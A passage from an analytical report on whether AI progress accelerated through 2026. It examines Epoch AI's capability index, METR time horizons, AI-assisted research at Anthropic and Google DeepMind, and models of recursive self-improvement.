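The faster pace had not clearly changed by then. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5. Fitting a line through every record in each period gives about 14 and 17 points a year, but chance could easily produce that difference. No model released by mid-August beat Fable 5, which left the record two points below the trend line, or about seven weeks behind. That was still within Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record.

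### METR's time horizons

METR measures time horizons by giving models software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, most of which skilled people have also attempted. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The table's estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last model's, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

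| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

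From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

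In January, the long-run trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours because recent growth looked faster, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A work week is about 40 hours, so the faster trend predicted the year much better than the old one.

The latest figures are the least certain. In the January 2026 task set, only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours from that set were unreliable. METR's tasks are also all self-contained, with clear criteria for success. A person who does similar work every day and already knows the project would often be faster than the people METR timed.

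These uncertainties affect the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. But the slope would also be wrong if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

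The time-horizon scale may have exaggerated the speed-up in 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A small improvement can therefore move a model quickly through this range, and going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the range at about the time of the apparent acceleration, when the horizon doubled about every 80 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

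The flat stretch of the scale can explain a burst in 2024, but not the fast growth since. If the scale had caused the whole acceleration, growth should have returned to its old pace afterwards, but it slowed only a little. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, which is nearly the same as METR's newest figure and much faster than the old 196 days.

### A break before the first reasoning model

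The timing seems to count against reasoning models as the cause. In an earlier analysis, at the end of 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that growth in the ECI rose by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and dated the change to April 2024. That was five months before o1-preview. (For METR's time horizon, the same analysis found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.)

The early date may come partly from fitting a bent line, whose two parts have to meet. Epoch AI's later study found a jump as well as a change of slope. On September 12, 2024, its line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models, about the same as the gains in the three model families above. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen before the jump to reach the later points, and therefore tends to date the change too early. Epoch AI's two lines, if extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven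 months before the first reasoning model came out.

But this answers only part of the objection, because non-reasoning models also improved faster in 2024. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the next twelve months, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points in either direction, so the first year may not have been quite so flat, but long reasoning can't explain the gains in the second year.

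Better training data and more reinforcement learning in ordinary models are plausible causes of the faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI cautions that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, since heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months. These changes coincided with the 2024 break, and the public data aren't enough to separate their effects.

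### Reinforcement learning from a low base

Another objection is that the faster pace can't last, because developers could greatly increase reinforcement learning with little extra computation only while they were doing little of it. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by 9%, and raising it to 100 nearly doubles the total. The next tenfold step makes the total 5.5 times as large. If each tenfold step brings a similar gain in ability, progress will be fast at first and then slow to the rate at which the company can add computing power.

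*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's January update, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November 2026, though the forecast could still prove right in 2027. Steady growth also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning still produces gains as large as before, since better pretraining or help from AI in research could have made up for a decline.

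The low-base account also does not fully fit the progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce eight-hour time horizons by August of that year, but the best models were well short of that. Greenblatt put the doubling time for these horizons at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 before that, and saw no very large jumps. The new training method led to faster progress, but without the sudden burst one might expect when companies scale up something cheap and effective.

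### Mathematics and code

The objection that has held up best is that the acceleration is narrower than the indexes suggest. Epoch AI found it on three measures that consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works most easily. Epoch AI noted that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the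 highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

Such results show that models are worse at judgment tasks than at programming, but models could still be improving equally fast at both. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the time horizons differed widely between them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google reported for AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. This record covers only four months at one company, but it suggests that benchmarks overstate how fast AI is improving at ordinary research work.

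### One change of slope or continuing acceleration

In the spring of 2026, some observers thought a second acceleration had begun. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Claude Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But outside estimates for Epoch AI's own version put the model on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute, and suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend.

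Recent models barely rose above the trend line. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it in April and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June, but the record then fell below the line. The index covers the best model from any company, so it can stay on trend even if one developer speeds up. METR estimates that Anthropic has done so, progressing at about twice its earlier pace since late 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

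Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note on OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. In late 2026, perplexity improved faster than its trend, but the ECI and METR's own index, MCI, did not. METR tentatively explains the gap by differences in how well models use additional output tokens. If so, a better base model doesn't automatically become an equally better reasoning model, and faster progress in one component doesn't necessarily speed up progress in the combination.

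A single increase in the rate of progress is an acceleration, but it doesn't imply another. A developer adds long reasoning to a base model once, so this step by itself would give a one-time gain. A lasting increase in the rate requires an ingredient that keeps growing faster than before, such as the amount of reinforcement learning. For the rate to keep rising, the growth of that ingredient would have to keep speeding up, or progress would have to speed up further progress. Combining the three ingredients doesn't by itself make either of these happen.

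Early on, it is hard to tell whether the ECI's slope changed once or has been rising steadily. To average 6 points a year in the non-reasoning period and 14 in the reasoning period, a steadily rising slope would have to reach about 19 points a year by June 2026. Starting from that month's record, the resulting curve would differ from the straight line implied by a single change by about one point in mid-August and less than four at the end of 2026, when Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record is ten points wide. By the end of 2027 they would be about 15 points apart, roughly a year of progress at the current pace.

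## AI used in AI research

A developer adds long reasoning to a model only once, but each new model can help build the next. The product of one combination becomes an ingredient of the next, as in models of combinatorial growth. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, yet the chip industry still needed ever more researchers to keep improving chips at the same rate. Whether AI research turns out differently depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

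### When feedback makes progress accelerate

Suppose that every improvement multiplies a model's ability by the same factor and raises the output of AI research by 30%. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. If each improvement takes 20% more work, it arrives in 92% (1.2/1.3) of the time the previous one took. If each takes 40% more work, it takes 8% longer to arrive than the previous one. The table shows how long each improvement takes if the first takes six months and the company adds no staff or computers.

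| Extra work per improvement | Wait for the 1st | 10th | 20th | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 2.9 months | 1.3 months | hyperbolic |
| 30% | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | exponential |
| 40% | 6 months | 11.7 months | 24.5 months | slower than exponential |

In the first row, the total wait never exceeds six and a half years, however many improvements there are. So feedback produces faster-than-exponential growth only if each improvement raises research output by more than the extra work the next one requires.

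Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this condition as a ratio:

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how strongly a gain in ability would raise research productivity if there were no obstacles. Only a share χ of that benefit remains after the testing, integration and training that lead to the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle when R is above 1, but the effect fades when R is below 1. In the table, R is 1.44 in the first row (ln 1.3 / ln 1.2), 1 in the second and 0.78 in the third.

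In Burtsev's model, a company that doubles its staff and computers progresses faster without changing R, so a steep trend is not evidence of self-amplifying feedback. A company can also pass R = 1 without noticing, because the extra growth is slow at first. However fast the research goes, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most R-fold per development cycle, or about twofold a year if R is 1.44 and a cycle takes six months.

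### How a bottleneck weakens the feedback

Suppose that coding makes up half of the work in AI research and that AI makes it 8 times as fast. A project that took 100 hours now takes 6.25 hours for coding and 50 hours for everything else, so the whole project is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 50 hours would remain, so the project could be at most twice as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 8 times as fast | That share instant |
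|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 20 |

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits research more as AI improves. If coding is half the work of a project, the first doubling of coding speed makes the whole project 33% faster, but going from 8 to 16 times the original speed adds only 6%. If each improvement takes 20% more work than the last, the first speedup more than makes up for the extra work, but the later one doesn't, even though AI is still getting better at coding.

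Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity and not quality.

The 1.8-fold result may be too low, because people change what they do when coding becomes faster. One Anthropic researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Economists often describe such substitution with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding and other work have equal weight, eight times as much code gives √8, or 2.8, times as much research, and research can keep growing without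 limit as the amount of code increases. Which calculation is more accurate depends on how well ten quick experiments can replace one well-chosen one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of these effects in one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

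Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. The public evidence for it is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
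| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, as Brinsa explains. The benchmark scores alone are therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

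METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, so some of the acceleration could be a return to a more normal pace. The comparison period was not especially slow for the industry, though, because it includes most of the first year of reasoning models, which Epoch AI found were improving two to three times as fast as other models.

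The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only public models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by 1.7. If the pace rose only 1.4-fold, which is the lower estimate, AI multiplied it by 1.3. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said the biggest of these was probably hiring. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that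 METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. The 80% is therefore much less certain than the acceleration itself.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate R. Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

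Anthropic was more cautious in the public version of its August report than in the private one. In the public version, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

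### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal index of model ability had kept rising at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computation and organizational investment.

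On November 29, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. (Recursive self-improvement means AI that helps to build its successors.)

The two statements from Google DeepMind can both be true. In the second row of the first table, each improvement needs 30% more work and AI supplies 30% more research output. AI contributes a lot in this case, since progress would slow without it, but the pace stays constant. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind than the October data covered. More frequent releases can also divide the same yearly progress into smaller steps. The October finding is better evidence about the pace because it comes from a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgment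 about causes.

The difference from Anthropic is harder to explain, but the companies may depend on AI to different degrees. At Google DeepMind, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the remaining 12% took no human time and the other 88% took as long as before, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast. AI surely saved time on many of that 88% too, but each change still had to wait for a person.

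Each company also used its own index, and a steady trend at Google DeepMind would not be far from the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, and Google DeepMind may have had less room to catch up. Epoch AI's public index shows almost no change in the industry's pace since GPT-5, though it leaves out unreleased models. A fair comparison would apply one index to both companies' models, including unreleased ones, and date each model by when its developer's staff could first use it.

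### Computation and experiments

If Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast, its researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, which many people find hard to believe. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model's ability depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that AI has sped up only the improvement in efficiency.

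By the estimates quoted earlier, computation grows 3.75-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 22.5-fold. To double that pace on a logarithmic scale, effective compute would have to grow 22.5², or about 506-fold, a year. Efficiency would then have to grow 135-fold a year instead of sixfold, which means 2.7 times as many doublings. This is within Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3.

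Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function in which labor and computation for experiments are about equally important. Getting 2.7 times as much progress from the same computers then takes 2.7², or roughly 7.5, times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 and raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold gain here means every researcher thinks, reads, talks and codes ten times as fast, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

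The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. With an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 2, labor would need to be only 2.9 times as productive by the same arithmetic.

Direct evidence about researchers' productivity is weak. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's figure, but they voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the result little weight. In METR's spring survey on the use of AI tools (METR, 2026), the median estimate was a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of respondents' work and a threefold gain in speed. The higher figure for speed makes sense if people use AI for many tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

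*My picture of the present in AI* had earlier estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4-fold at the start of 2026 and 1.6-fold a few months later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes even a fourfold speed-up of all staff activities as very unlikely for the models of that time. A rise from 1.6-fold to tenfold within a year would be extraordinary. If those earlier estimates were right, either AI's usefulness rose very quickly over the summer, or METR's twofold figure is too high or is due more to causes other than AI.

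An experiment that assigns some tasks to be done with AI and others without it would be more reliable than opinions about how much AI helps. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the follow-up gave no reliable figure. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed many of the people who benefited most. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

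Skeptics can also reject Cotra's Cobb–Douglas assumption. If experiments take up half of a project's time and nothing can replace them, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic removed the details. A new method that halves the computation needed to train a model also lets a company run twice as many experiments of the same quality on its existing computers. This helps less with scale-dependent improvements, which researchers may miss unless they run large experiments.

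### Research judgment

Another objection is that choosing what to try matters more than trying it quickly, since ten fast experiments can all lead nowhere. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. If judgment stays with people, it will limit how fast the rest of the work can go.

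One reply is that plentiful testing can partly make up for poor judgment. In Weitzman's model of invention, faster implementation helps even if the ideas don't improve. This works only while there are spare computers to test the ideas on. Another reply is that AI's judgment may improve. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon contribute more autonomously, but these signs are too vague to put into a growth model.

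The evidence for acceleration comes from tasks that can be graded clearly, where judgment matters least. Anthropic's index could therefore rise twice as fast while its models' ability to choose research directions improved no faster than before. In that case, the feedback would weaken as soon as implementation no longer took up most of the research effort.

### Forecasts of self-improvement

Several forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026. All of the update's authors now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress a great deal. The earliest of their previous forecasts gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They now give AI a 35% to 65% chance of outperforming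 top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so any error in that estimate carries over to the forecast. The estimate was still a surprise. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier forecast for 2025 had been too high, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

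Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation requires R to stay above 1. A doubling of the pace does not establish this, because it could be a one-time change.

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computation, new kinds of AI, large groups of agents and recursive improvement. They think the pathways could operate in parallel and that the same trends could contribute to several of them. Cheaper effective compute, for example, would allow larger training runs, more agents, longer reasoning and faster self-improvement. This applies the interaction claim to whole research programs.

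If each pathway advances at a constant percentage rate, their combined progress is exponential, like the growth of effective compute. Progress becomes faster than exponential only if advances on one pathway raise the growth rate of another, for example if agents discover better training methods at an increasing rate. The pathways also compete, since a chip that is training a larger model can't run agents at the same time. Genewein and colleagues treat the frictions as an open research question, and accept that exponential growth in effective compute might produce only linear growth in new abilities.

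In Burtsev's model, feedback can greatly speed up progress and still limit itself. The model sets today's ability at 0 and the limit of the present research approach at 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad human-level competence, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to match expert surveys. The peak values of R below follow from the model's formulas.

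| Strength of feedback (a) | Peak R | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, R never comes near 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the third row, R exceeds 1 only while ability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, well before AGI. After that, the difficulty of further progress grows faster than feedback can offset. AGI still arrives 11 years earlier than it would without feedback, because the lead gained by then remains.

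These years are not predictions. Burtsev says that existing data do not determine how strong the feedback is or how quickly progress gets harder. The self-limiting result follows from the model's assumption that the present approach has a fixed limit at which σ is infinite, so R must eventually fall to zero. A new kind of AI could move the limit and start another period of self-amplifying progress, which is one way Genewein's pathways could reinforce each other.

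Feedback can also pass between companies. Suppose that two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and that improvements borrowed from the other add 0.4. Each laboratory's feedback would fade on its own, but together they have an R of 1.1, so the feedback amplifies itself. In Burtsev's simulations, three companies that share improvements freely take 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though the open group puts 20% less effort into research. By this logic, the redactions that prevent outsiders from checking METR's estimate may also slow the industry down, if competitors would otherwise have used the information.
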